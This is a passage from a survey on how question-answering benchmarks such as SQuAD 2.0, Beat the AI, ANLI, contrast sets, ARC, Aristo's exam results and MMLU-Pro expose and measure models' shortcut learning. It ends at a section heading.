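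The negation cue also caused models to make errors. According to the survey by Ho and colleagues, Tran's group added negated text to passages and found that systems trained on SQuAD 2.0 then abstained on many answerable questions.

Systems that learn to abstain on one dataset also tend to do so poorly on others. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) report in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* that a top system trained on SQuAD 2.0 did considerably worse on unanswerable questions from elsewhere. Writers who can see the passage introduce new biases, so Gardner and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on more comprehensive reading tests, recommend instead having people write questions before they see it and having others check whether it contains the answer. This method gives less control over difficulty, since nobody ensures that the passage contains a tempting wrong answer.

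### Writing questions that a model gets wrong

SQuAD 2.0's designers had to guess which questions would be hard for a system. Another approach is to let question writers test each question on a system. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) did this with SQuAD's paragraphs and answer format. A model trained on SQuAD should already have learned the dataset's shortcuts, so testing questions on it should screen out those that the shortcuts can solve.

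The procedure runs as follows:

1. A crowdworker reads a paragraph, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the same question.
3. A program calculates the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins, and the worker has to try again. For example, "New York City" counts as a win for the model if the worker highlighted "New York".
4. If the F1 is 40% or lower, the worker wins and the question enters the dataset.
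5. For development and test questions, three other people also try to answer. If none of them gives the worker's answer, Bartolo and colleagues discard the question.

The last step matters because a worker can beat the model by highlighting the wrong phrase. Without that step, the procedure would collect the workers' mistakes along with the model's.

Bartolo and colleagues made three datasets of 12,000 questions each, with a different model as the opponent for each one (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa). The table compares the datasets. The human score is the F1 of a randomly chosen person on the test questions that passed the check.

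| Opponent | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Questions that passed the check | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7% |

When question writers had to fool a stronger model, they wrote questions that were harder for people too. It is less clear whether this extra difficulty is desirable, since ambiguous questions also lower human scores.

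The new questions contained fewer of SQuAD's best-known cues. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the set written against RoBERTa. Fewer answers were dates, names or numbers. Bartolo and colleagues also classified 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader has to do to answer them. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions and 8% of those written against BiDAF. The new questions more often required readers to use outside knowledge or combine facts from different sentences.

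Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. By design, the BERT model that question writers worked against got none of their questions exactly right. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, it got 18.9% of the test questions exactly right. They suggest using several models as the opponent to avoid this.

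### Transfer between weaker and stronger opponents

If each dataset captured only one model's faults, training on it would help little with questions written against another model. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on questions from every source. The table gives F1 scores, with training sources in rows and test sources in columns.

| | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
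|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD** | 82.8% | 53.8% | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| **Against BiDAF** | 80.0% | 64.3% | 51.5% | 39.9% |
| **Against BERT** | 75.1% | 60.7% | 49.8% | 38.8% |
| **Against RoBERTa** | 72.1% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 41.0% |

RoBERTa did almost as well on its hardest questions after training on questions written against BiDAF, by far the weakest of the three models, as it did after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. BERT showed much the same pattern. The datasets must therefore have something in common beyond the faults of a single model. BiDAF learned almost nothing from any of the new datasets, and its F1 on SQuAD fell from 54.3% to about 20%.

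Training only on the new questions made RoBERTa worse at ordinary ones, especially when the new questions had been written against a stronger model. Its score on SQuAD fell by 2.8 points after training on the set written against BiDAF, and by 10.7 after training on the set written against RoBERTa itself. The drop disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the new questions to the whole SQuAD training set. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD then stayed at about 86.5%, and its F1 on the questions written against it rose from 26.7% to 45.9%.

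Bartolo and colleagues also acknowledge that such tests become less challenging as models improve. After training on all four sources, RoBERTa scored 74.1% on the questions written against BiDAF, only 4.4 points below the human score, so that test left little room for improvement in the year it appeared.

### Adversarial NLI

The best-known dataset of this kind, *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019), tests natural language inference. Nie, Williams and colleagues gave each worker a short passage as the premise and one of the three labels. The worker had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would label differently. When the model did give a different label, other people checked the item.

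They did this in three rounds. The opponent was BERT in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in the next two, and each new opponent had also trained on items from the earlier rounds. The word "nobody" illustrates the reason for this extra training. It was a reliable sign of contradiction in SNLI, so a model trained on SNLI will label most hypotheses containing it as contradictions. Workers can therefore fool the model by using the word in an entailed hypothesis, but not in a real contradiction. If all the new items came from a single round, "nobody" could become a sign that the label is *not* contradiction, which would be an equally useful shortcut. An opponent that has trained on the first round will have learned this reversed cue, so workers in the next round cannot rely on it.

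The same logic applies to filtering questions after they are written. ARC's harder part, for example, consists of questions that weak programs had missed, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test revised to be harder for current models. Later sections cover both.

### The dispute over writing against a model

Critics object that a test made from one model's failures measures that model's weaknesses rather than reading ability. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the procedure can remove whatever the model already does well, even if the task requires it. Suppose the model handles negation perfectly but confuses dates. Workers will soon stop writing questions about negation and write about dates instead. A later system that handles dates well but fails at negation would then get an excellent score.

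*Beat the AI* contains some evidence that the model people write questions against affects the kinds of questions they write. Comparisons, such as which of two things is larger, made up 11% of the sampled questions written against BiDAF, but only 1% of those against BERT and 3% of those against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues think BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, so question writers used more of them against it. The choice of model can also affect which system scores higher. After training on all the datasets, BERT beat RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa (54.2% to 52.7%), and RoBERTa beat BERT on the questions written against BERT (65.1% to 62.2%).

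Workers might also learn to reword an easy question until the model gets it wrong. Gardner and colleagues called this "wordsmithing" in 2019 and found it unsatisfying, but they recommended the method overall.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on questions written to fool a model improves performance (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*). They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or without a model involved. Random assignment matters because workers who volunteer to fool a model may differ from others. Models trained on the questions meant to fool a model usually did better on other datasets made that way, but worse on a varied collection of ordinary datasets.

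This agrees fairly well with the details of Bartolo and colleagues' more encouraging results, though the two seem to conflict. In *Beat the AI*, the big improvement on an outside dataset was on DROP, whose workers had also written their questions against BiDAF. RoBERTa's F1 there rose from 39.4% to 55.4% when questions written against BiDAF replaced SQuAD questions in training. On Natural Questions, whose questions were not written against a model, F1 was 62.8% after training on SQuAD questions, 66.9% after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 61.6% after training on questions written against RoBERTa.

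Defenders of the method reply that such data can be combined with other data and collected over several rounds. Adding SQuAD's own questions to the training data removed the drop in performance on SQuAD, and collecting questions against several models would make the result depend less on any one of them. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets researchers collect new questions against new models, so the test can change as the models do. These replies are convincing for training data and for finding out where a particular model fails. They are less convincing for a fixed test used to rank systems, because scores from different years are hard to compare if the test keeps changing, and if it stops, its questions still reflect the last model they were collected against.

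### Editing an item until its answer changes

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) wanted to keep models out of the writing process for this reason. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, they had experts, in most cases the dataset's creators, make small changes to existing test items. The changes usually reverse the correct answer but keep most of the wording and any cues in it. A contrast set is an original item plus its edited versions.

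One pair comes from MC-TACO, a dataset about how often things happen and how long they last:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage** | A woman meets Tom, an old flame who has become an alcoholic. | A woman meets Tom, an old flame who takes good care of his health. |
| **Question** | How often does Tom drink? | How often does Tom drink? |
| **Suggested answer** | Every other night | Every other night |
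| **Correct label** | Likely | Unlikely |

A system might label the answer "likely" because "every other night" is a sensible reply to a question about drinking. That label is right for the original, so an ordinary test would count it as a success. But the system would give the same label to the edited version, where the label is wrong.

This approach changes the right answer and checks whether the system's answer changes with it. Jia and Liang did the reverse, adding distracting sentences that left the right answer unchanged but led the systems to change their answers.

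To measure this, Gardner and colleagues use consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the system gets every item right, including the original:

consistency = sets with all items correct / all sets

With pairs like the one about Tom, a system that ignores the edit gets one of the two right. Its accuracy is 50%, which might look like partial success, but its consistency is 0%. Random guessing between two labels would give 25% consistency. For datasets with extractive answers, an answer counts as correct if its F1 is above 0.8.

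The table shows results on the five reading datasets, each from a system that was among the best at the time. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for BoolQ.

| Dataset | What it tests | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref | Who or what a pronoun refers to | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
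| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new situation | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions typed into Google | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO | How often and how long things happen | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Consistency has to be lower than accuracy because it requires several right answers together, so the figures in the last column look worse than they are. BoolQ's 59.0% is rather good, since its sets contain almost five edited questions on average. The ROPES result is more worrying because every set is only a pair. The system got both items right in 17.6% of pairs and the original right in 47.7%, so when it answered the original correctly, it also got the edited version right only about 37% of the time. That is hardly better than its 32.5% accuracy on all edited items, so a correct answer to the original was poor evidence that the system had understood the situation.

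ROPES also suggests that edits at the writing stage have limits. Its crowdworkers had already written many questions in pairs, such as which city would have more trees and which would have fewer, so a system that relied on a cue common to both questions would get one of them wrong. The 2020 edits changed other things, such as the background text. In one case, a plant hormone that had caused growth now stopped it. The system still lost 15 points on the edited versions.

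Edited items might simply be harder than the originals. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items from each of four datasets, and an edited version of each item. Nobody answered items they had written. On ROPES, they scored 76.0% on the originals and 73.0% on the edited items. On Quoref, they fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. This 6.8-point drop is almost half the system's 15.1-point drop, so greater difficulty may explain a good part of the Quoref result. They did not report human scores for DROP, BoolQ or MC-TACO, two of which had the largest system drops.

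For DROP, a breakdown of 100 edited items helps explain the cause. The system did best, with an F1 of 67.5%, on the 38 items to which the editors had added a step of reasoning, even though this makes a question harder for anyone. It did worst, at 47.3%, on the 25 items in which the editors had changed the order of events. DROP has many questions about which of two events in a war came first, and its passages usually describe events in the order they happened, so a system can do well by choosing whichever event the passage mentions first. The edits changed the dates, or the order in which the passage or question mentions the events. The system's score on these items is about what random guessing between two events would give, though 25 items are too few to say much more.

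Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a system has failed to learn something, but not that it has learned it, because nobody can write every possible edit. The edits may also have their own patterns. Three people wrote all 947 edited items for DROP in about 16 hours, and a system trained on those items could learn the writers' habits. Gardner and colleagues therefore published edited items for testing but not for training. They also advise dataset creators to write the edits before releasing a dataset, because anyone who writes them later knows where existing models fail, which may influence the edits.

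### Using these tests on models from 2025 and 2026

SQuAD 2.0 now attracts little competition. In May 2024, the newest entries on Stanford's leaderboard were from September 2023, and the best of these, a modified RoBERTa, scored six points below the 2021 record. The leaderboard scores are also a poor standard for current language models. Most came from systems trained on the dataset's own questions, about a third of which are unanswerable, so those systems learned how often to abstain. A general-purpose model has only its instructions to tell it when to abstain. It may also answer in a full sentence, which lowers its F1 score even if the sentence is correct.

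We would probably learn little about a current model from the questions written against BiDAF, since RoBERTa had almost reached the human score on them by 2020. ANLI is still in use, and the later section on memorised test items gives results from 2026.

Contrast sets can help detect whether a model has memorised the original test, because such a model will repeat the original answer on the edited item and get it wrong. But the edited items have been public since 2020, so a current model may have seen both versions. Researchers who want to rule this out have to write new edits. Gardner and colleagues took one to three minutes per item to write theirs for most datasets.

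## Science exams answered by search and word association

Word matching also works on ARC. Its questions come without a passage, but the web contains plenty of school science to search. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016) described two simple programs that answer questions this way. ARC's creators later used both to decide which questions counted as hard.

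### Two simple solvers

Both programs draw on the same collection of web text, about 50 billion words long. The retrieval solver checks whether the collection states an answer outright:

1. It joins the question to one of the options and sends the result to a search engine.
2. It takes the highest-ranked sentence that shares at least one content word with the question and at least one with the option.
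3. It gives the option that sentence's search score, which is higher when more of the query's words occur in the sentence.
4. It does the same for the other options and picks the one with the highest score.

For the question about which property of air a barometer measures, the search finds "Air pressure is measured with a barometer" and several sentences like it. The solver picks "pressure" without any information about what pressure is.

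The association solver does not look for a statement. It measures how strongly the words of the question and the words of an option go together, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each expression in the text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both within ten words of each other. For example, p(x) might be 0.001 for "barometer" and p(y) might be 0.002 for "pressure". If the two words were unrelated, they would occur together with a probability of 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002. If p(x, y) is actually 0.00004, they occur together 20 times as often as expected by chance, and the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0, and words that occur together less often than expected by chance have a negative PMI.

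The solver calculates the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every pairing of an expression from the question with one from an answer option. The expressions are single words, sequences of two or three words, and pairs of words with a gap between them. The solver picks the option with the highest average PMI. If "pressure" had a PMI of 3.0 with "barometer", 1.5 with "air" and 0 with "measure", its average would be 1.5. If "humidity" had values of 2.1, 1.2 and 0 with the same words, its average would be 1.1, and the solver would choose "pressure" over it.

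Both solvers fail on another question: "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. Luster is the way a surface shines, so a pupil who knows the word can tell that it is visible. But the collection has no sentence saying that a mineral's luster can be determined by looking at it, and "mineral" is strongly associated with "hardness", a wrong option.

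It is debatable whether the solvers take a shortcut here, because the link between "barometer" and "pressure" is also the fact being tested. Changing the question would distinguish association from knowledge. If the question were which property a barometer does *not* measure, the association solver would probably still choose "pressure", because one added word hardly changes the averages.

Exam questions can be even easier to look up. Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, discusses a question from New York's fourth-grade exam that asks what the movement of soil by wind or water is called. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, searched Google for almost exactly that phrase and found dozens of pages that used it to define erosion.

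### The 2016 Allen AI Science Challenge

In October 2015, the Allen Institute opened a contest for programs that answer multiple-choice science questions written for eighth-graders, who are about 13. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams competed for a first prize of $50,000. The organisers hid the final test's 2,583 real questions among about 18,700 artificial ones so that nobody could answer them by hand.

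A plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31%, and the next two teams were about a point behind. Linhart's program combined 15 small models that drew on searches of study guides, textbooks and Wikipedia. He estimated that the searches alone could have reached 55%. The models also used the form of the question, such as the length of the options, whether they were numbers, and whether one of them was "none of the above". These features can help only if right and wrong options tend to differ in form, so the extra four points or so suggest that exams by professional writers also contain annotation artefacts.

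All three winning teams relied mainly on search. They told the organisers that a program would need deeper reasoning about the questions to score 80% or more. One question that all three programs missed asks what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. The correct answer is that the continents are continually moving, but another option is that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago. A search can confirm the statement about dinosaurs, but it does not show that the statement is unrelated to earthquakes.

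### How ARC separates easy from hard

In a test like this, a team can gain several points by improving its search without making progress on the earthquake question. In 2018, Clark and colleagues therefore used the two simple solvers to sort ARC's 7,787 questions. The 2,590 questions that both solvers missed became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

They then tested other systems on both sets. TupleInference looks for links between the question and facts extracted from sentences. DGEM is an NLI system that judges whether a retrieved sentence implies an answer. BiDAF, the reading system from the SQuAD experiments, received a paragraph made of retrieved sentences.

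| System | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver, original text collection | 74.5% | 1.0% |
| Association solver, original text collection | 77.8% | 2.0% |
| Retrieval solver, new text collection | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| TupleInference | 60.8% | 23.8% |
| DGEM | 59.0% | 27.1% |
| BiDAF | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The first two solvers scored slightly above zero on the Challenge Set only because they received partial credit for some ties. Among the rest, TupleInference reached 61% on the Easy Set, and simple search did slightly better. No system scored significantly above chance on the Challenge Set.

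### Hard for whom?

A challenge question is one that two specific programs both missed when they used one specific collection of text. Luck must have played some part in which questions qualified, because if both programs had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75² = 44% of the questions, and those would now be in the Easy Set.

Clark and colleagues also ran the retrieval solver on a new collection of 14 million science sentences. Its score on the Challenge Set rose from 1.0% to 20.3%, still somewhat below chance, which they suspect is because both collections contain some of the same text supporting wrong options. The rise shows that the near-zero score depended heavily on the original collection, but the result also supports the filter. With the new collection, the solver got about 49% of all ARC test questions right, and it should have scored about the same on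 the Challenge Set if its earlier mistakes had been accidents of the old collection. Most Challenge Set questions are therefore hard for simple search in general.

Some questions in the ARC Challenge Set may be hard because systems search poorly, not because the questions require reasoning. Nearly all the other systems began with a search similar to the one that had failed on these questions, so they inherited its failures, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. Musa, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge*, found that a poor rule for using the results made this worse. The ARC baselines pooled the search results for all the options and kept only the eight sentences with the highest search scores, so an option could drop out before the system had compared it with any evidence. When Musa and colleagues kept the two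 best sentences for each option instead, the accuracy of their NLI system on the Challenge Set rose from 25.1% to 31.6%. Better search queries raised it to about 33%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the rule, which did not improve the system's ability to reason.

Some challenge questions may be hard because they are faulty. The ARC paper gives two typical challenge questions, the one about luster and one about a student whose bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The expected explanation is that the smooth road has less friction. Four years before ARC, Davis pointed out in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) that this physics is wrong. A bicycle needs friction to move at all, and once the wheels roll without slipping, more friction should make little difference. A rough road is slow because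 the bicycle keeps going up and down, so none of the answer options is correct.

### Which questions need reasoning?

Clark and colleagues had sorted 100 challenge questions by the kind of knowledge and reasoning they seemed to require. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues thought the categories too vague and wrote definitions for them in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018). Ten annotators then used the definitions to label challenge questions, and at least three people labelled each of 192 questions.

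Annotators agreed unanimously on the main kind of knowledge needed for 64 questions, but on the main kind of reasoning for only 27. Boratko and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, as 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning. The reasoning figure must be a mistake, because Fleiss' kappa cannot fall below −0.5 with three or more annotators. The counts still show that annotators found it hard to agree on what reasoning a question requires.

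The reasoning a science question requires depends on what information the reader already has. For example, one question asks how giant redwood trees change energy, and the answer is that they turn solar energy into chemical energy. A reader who finds a sentence saying this about trees only has to match it to the option. A reader who finds only that plants do this must also know that trees are plants. The same question can therefore test reasoning in one system and search in another, depending on the text each has seen.

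Boratko and colleagues also had annotators rewrite search queries and mark the sentences they considered relevant. A reading system called DrQA answered 7 of 47 questions correctly with sentences from an ordinary search, and 27 with the sentences the annotators had chosen. This suggests that finding the right text was a bigger obstacle than reading it. But the annotators had already done some of the reasoning. One searched for "metals are solid at room temperatures", which requires an idea of how to solve the question. It is also unclear how hard the 47 questions were, because Musa and colleagues, seven of whom had worked on the earlier paper, describe them as coming from the Easy Set.

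### Aristo's exam results

Aristo is a question-answering system that the Allen Institute began developing in 2014. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that it scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade science exam, and contrasts this with the contest winner's 59.3% three years earlier. The two scores come from different questions, since the contest used material licensed from private companies. A better comparison is Aristo's own earlier score on the eighth-grade New York exam, which *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) gave as 63%.

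The 91.6% score is 109 correct answers out of 119, so the sampling error is about five points either way. Aristo attempted only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up roughly a quarter of the eighth-grade exam.

Aristo combines eight solvers, including the two simple ones, but most of the improvement came from pretrained language models. One of its solvers retrieves text for each option and gives it to RoBERTa along with the question and the option. RoBERTa scores each option, and the solver picks the highest. The researchers had fine-tuned RoBERTa on RACE, a set of English reading exams, and then on science questions. This solver still uses search to find text, but it relates the text to the question with a model that encodes far more about language than the simple solvers do.

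### Testing Aristo for shortcuts

Clark and colleagues ran several checks on whether Aristo's scores depended on shortcuts. In the first, they trained a version of the RoBERTa solver on the answer options alone, without the question or any retrieved text. It scored 38% across all the test sets, compared with 25% for guessing. The options therefore contain some clues, but these cannot explain most of Aristo's 91.6% score. Even if Aristo guessed correctly on 38% of the questions it did not otherwise know, it would need to answer about 86% of all questions by other means to reach that score. The next section describes the same test on newer language models.

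For the second check, they doubled the number of options from four to eight, choosing wrong options that misled Aristo, and retrained it on the new questions. Scores fell by about 10%. Some drop was likely anyway, since there were more wrong options to pick from. But the retraining makes the result harder to interpret, because Aristo may have learned to recognise the kind of wrong option that the procedure added. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF had similarly learned where their distracting sentences appeared.

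The third check used exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not yet available when the project began and were not part of its datasets. Aristo averaged 92.8% on the three fourth-grade exams and 93.3% on the eighth-grade ones. This is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to the original test questions. It is weaker evidence of how Aristo would handle unfamiliar questions, because the fourth-grade exam, as Davis had noticed, uses very similar problems from year to year.

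Clark and colleagues also examined 30 of the 248 questions that the RoBERTa solver got wrong in a development set of 1,151:

- In 17 cases, none of the retrieved sentences supported the right answer. One question asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and no sentence compared the two birds.
- Eight questions depended on a situation or statements given in the question itself. In one, a student gives different amounts of garlic to samples of fungus, and the system has to identify the independent variable.
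- In four cases, the system had good evidence for the right answer and still chose another. It had read that people often measure distances to the stars in light years, but it chose the astronomical unit, which is used within the solar system.
- In the last case, it had found text suggesting that a rubber ball might float, and chose that over a table tennis ball.

They conclude that Aristo will usually answer correctly if it finds suitable text. The sample includes only questions that Aristo got wrong, so it cannot establish this. One would also need to know how often Aristo had suitable text for the questions it got right.

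Artificial questions for which Aristo had no special training give more direct evidence that it did more than match words. In one set, Aristo was given a short text describing four people and had to pick the one who was *not* tall. It scored 94%. When it had to pick the person who had two given properties, it scored 98%, falling to 80% with five properties. Another test used pairs of questions that differ in one word, such as "negative" or "positive", so that the right answer changes. Aristo got both right in 67.1% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. An average of word associations would give much the same answer to both questions. But Aristo scored only 6% when asked how many objects someone was holding after picking up and dropping things. This was worse than guessing because it often chose "three", which was rarely correct.

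### ARC after 2018

Pretrained language models also greatly raised scores on the Challenge Set. By November 2018, the best system on the public leaderboard, which used such a model, had reached 42.3%. In 2023, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-4 with 25 example questions in the prompt.

A model that scores 96.3% gets about 43 of the 1,172 test questions wrong, and some of those questions may be faulty, like the one about the bicycle. The best current models score so close to the maximum that the Challenge Set is hardly useful for ranking them any more. A model's score also depends on whether it sees the answer options together or one at a time, which a later section covers.

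### Davis's objection to exams

In his 2014 paper, Davis argued that even a perfect exam score would be weak evidence that a program understands science. Examiners want to distinguish between pupils, so they leave out whatever "any fool knows". They never ask whether a watermelon will fit into a sandwich bag if you fold it, or whether you can see with your eyes closed. A pupil who can name the properties of minerals surely knows these things, but a program may answer the same exam questions without knowing them.

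Exams can also reward a program for ignoring facts about the world. One question on New York's 2014 fourth-grade exam lists the noon temperatures on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and pupils must predict the next. The expected answer is 54, although weather does not follow such a rule. Davis points out that it is much easier to write a program that continues the sequence than one that recognises the question as nonsense.

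Davis was wrong that exam problems could not be solved with statistics over surface features. Within two years, a plain search of Wikipedia answered 40.7% of the contest questions, and the simple solvers later answered about half of ARC's. His error strengthens his main argument, because a program needs even less understanding to do well than he had assumed.

Clark and Etzioni replied that exams do test common sense, but indirectly. In one of their examples, a student feels smooth objects in a bag without looking and has to say which property she can identify. The answer is shape, not colour. To answer, she must know that touch reveals shape, that colour has to be seen, and that a bag filled with objects contains those objects. Clark and Etzioni also warned that researchers who write their own common-sense questions will favour their own idea of common sense.

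The second point is a fair criticism of Davis's alternative, a test made of questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. In one of his sample questions, Ed's father was in Boston and his mother in Los Angeles when Ed was born, and the program has to say where Ed was born. The first point is weaker because it shows how a person would answer the question about the bag, while a program might just associate "feels" with "shape". Whether an exam tests common sense therefore depends partly on who or what is taking it.

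By 2019, Clark and colleagues had accepted much of the objection. They called exams a partial test of machine intelligence and agreed that Aristo would struggle with several kinds of question Davis had proposed, such as simple counting. But they maintained that its answers to the artificial questions showed some form of reasoning.

Davis repeated his argument, with Aristo's results in mind, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a later chapter for the OECD. He wrote that a program might be able to say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not whether it is possible to fold a watermelon. He did not report trying this on Aristo. Current language models answer the watermelon question easily, but it has been on the web since 2014, so they may have learned the answer from discussions of Davis's papers.

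## Choosing the right option without seeing the question

A system's choices-only accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test when it is given the answer options but not the question. A version of Aristo's solver trained only on answer options scored 38% on science questions this way. Later language models score higher without such training. Researchers agree that choices-only accuracy is often far above chance, but disagree about what it implies about the test or the model.

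### Four clues in one item

One ARC question has the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave a language model only these options and asked it to pick one and explain its choice. The model's explanation identified two possible odd ones out, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. The model chose trees on the grounds that a teacher would probably ask "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" rather than a question about metals. Balepur and colleagues present this as a case in which the model inferred the original question.

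The same item could give the answer away in other ways if it were written slightly differently. If the third option were "trees, provided that people replant them", its length would be a clue. If someone had written the three wrong options later and ended each with a full stop, the difference in style would be a clue.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found clues of both kinds in MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. One question asks which components of other cells bacteria lack. The right option lists six components, while the other nine list three each. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly. Nine options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the right one is a bare "0", so a system could answer correctly just by picking the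 option without a unit. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was given the question and the options, calculated the change for the gas without including the surroundings and wrongly chose 3.2 J/K.

### Language models with a handful of examples

The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 learned their cues from large training sets. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to show that language models can do better than chance using the options alone after seeing only a few examples. They gave four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) between 5 and 25 solved items with the questions removed, followed by a new set of options. The items came from ARC's Challenge Set, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text.

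In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model was significantly more accurate than the majority baseline, which always picks the letter most often correct. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style probably helped.

Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They gave the models each question with the right answer printed four times, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter of the right answer. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do better than guessing, and the models almost never did. This check would miss a model that had memorised the wording of an answer and could pick it from a list.

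Balepur and colleagues also showed the models one option at a time and had them label it true or false. To compare these labels with a choice among four options, they gave each item a score:

- 1/*m* if the model labelled *m* options true and the right one was among them
- 0 if it labelled only wrong options true
- 1/4 if it labelled none true

A model that labelled both trees and aluminium true would score 1/2. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw each option alone than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher with single options, perhaps because some machine-written endings are recognisable without a human-written one beside them.

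In a last experiment, the models had to write the missing question and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, they were about as accurate this way as when they chose an option directly. Balepur and colleagues read the questions Llama 2 wrote for 50 ARC items it got right and 50 it got wrong. For the items it got right, 43 of the questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those 43 matched the original question in meaning. None of the questions for the items it got wrong matched the original. The researchers concluded that models sometimes recover the question, but that this cannot explain all of their accuracy when they see only the options.

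### Training a model to read only the options

A model with a few examples may overlook cues that are there. Chandak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not seen in training. Because the tests have different numbers of options, the scores need rescaling before one can compare them:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

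This gives (39 − 25)/75, or about 19%, for MMLU and (41 − 10)/90, or about 34%, for MMLU-Pro. The result is the share of items a system would have to answer correctly with certainty to get its score if it guessed at random on the rest.

| Test | Options | Choices-only accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
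| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |

SuperGPQA covers graduate-level knowledge in 285 subjects. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. Its questions originally had four options, but other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer, so its creators cut the options to two. The fine-tuned model still chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing the question.

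Raw accuracy without the question is similar on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but after rescaling, MMLU-Pro is clearly more vulnerable to this shortcut. The likely cause is that a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the additional wrong options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong options from different language models resemble one another and differ from those that people write. If a system could recognise and rule out all six added options in an item, it would be left with four, as in MMLU. If it then did as well as it does on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% that Chandak and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro. This is only arithmetic, and the two tests do not have identical questions, but it shows that a recognisable machine style would be enough to explain the result.

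Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so the fine-tuned model's score does not show what models do in an ordinary test. DeBERTa, an older BERT-type model with about 500 million parameters, could also find the cues. After the same kind of training, it reached similar accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2, but it learned nothing useful on the tests with ten options.

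### Guessing the hidden question

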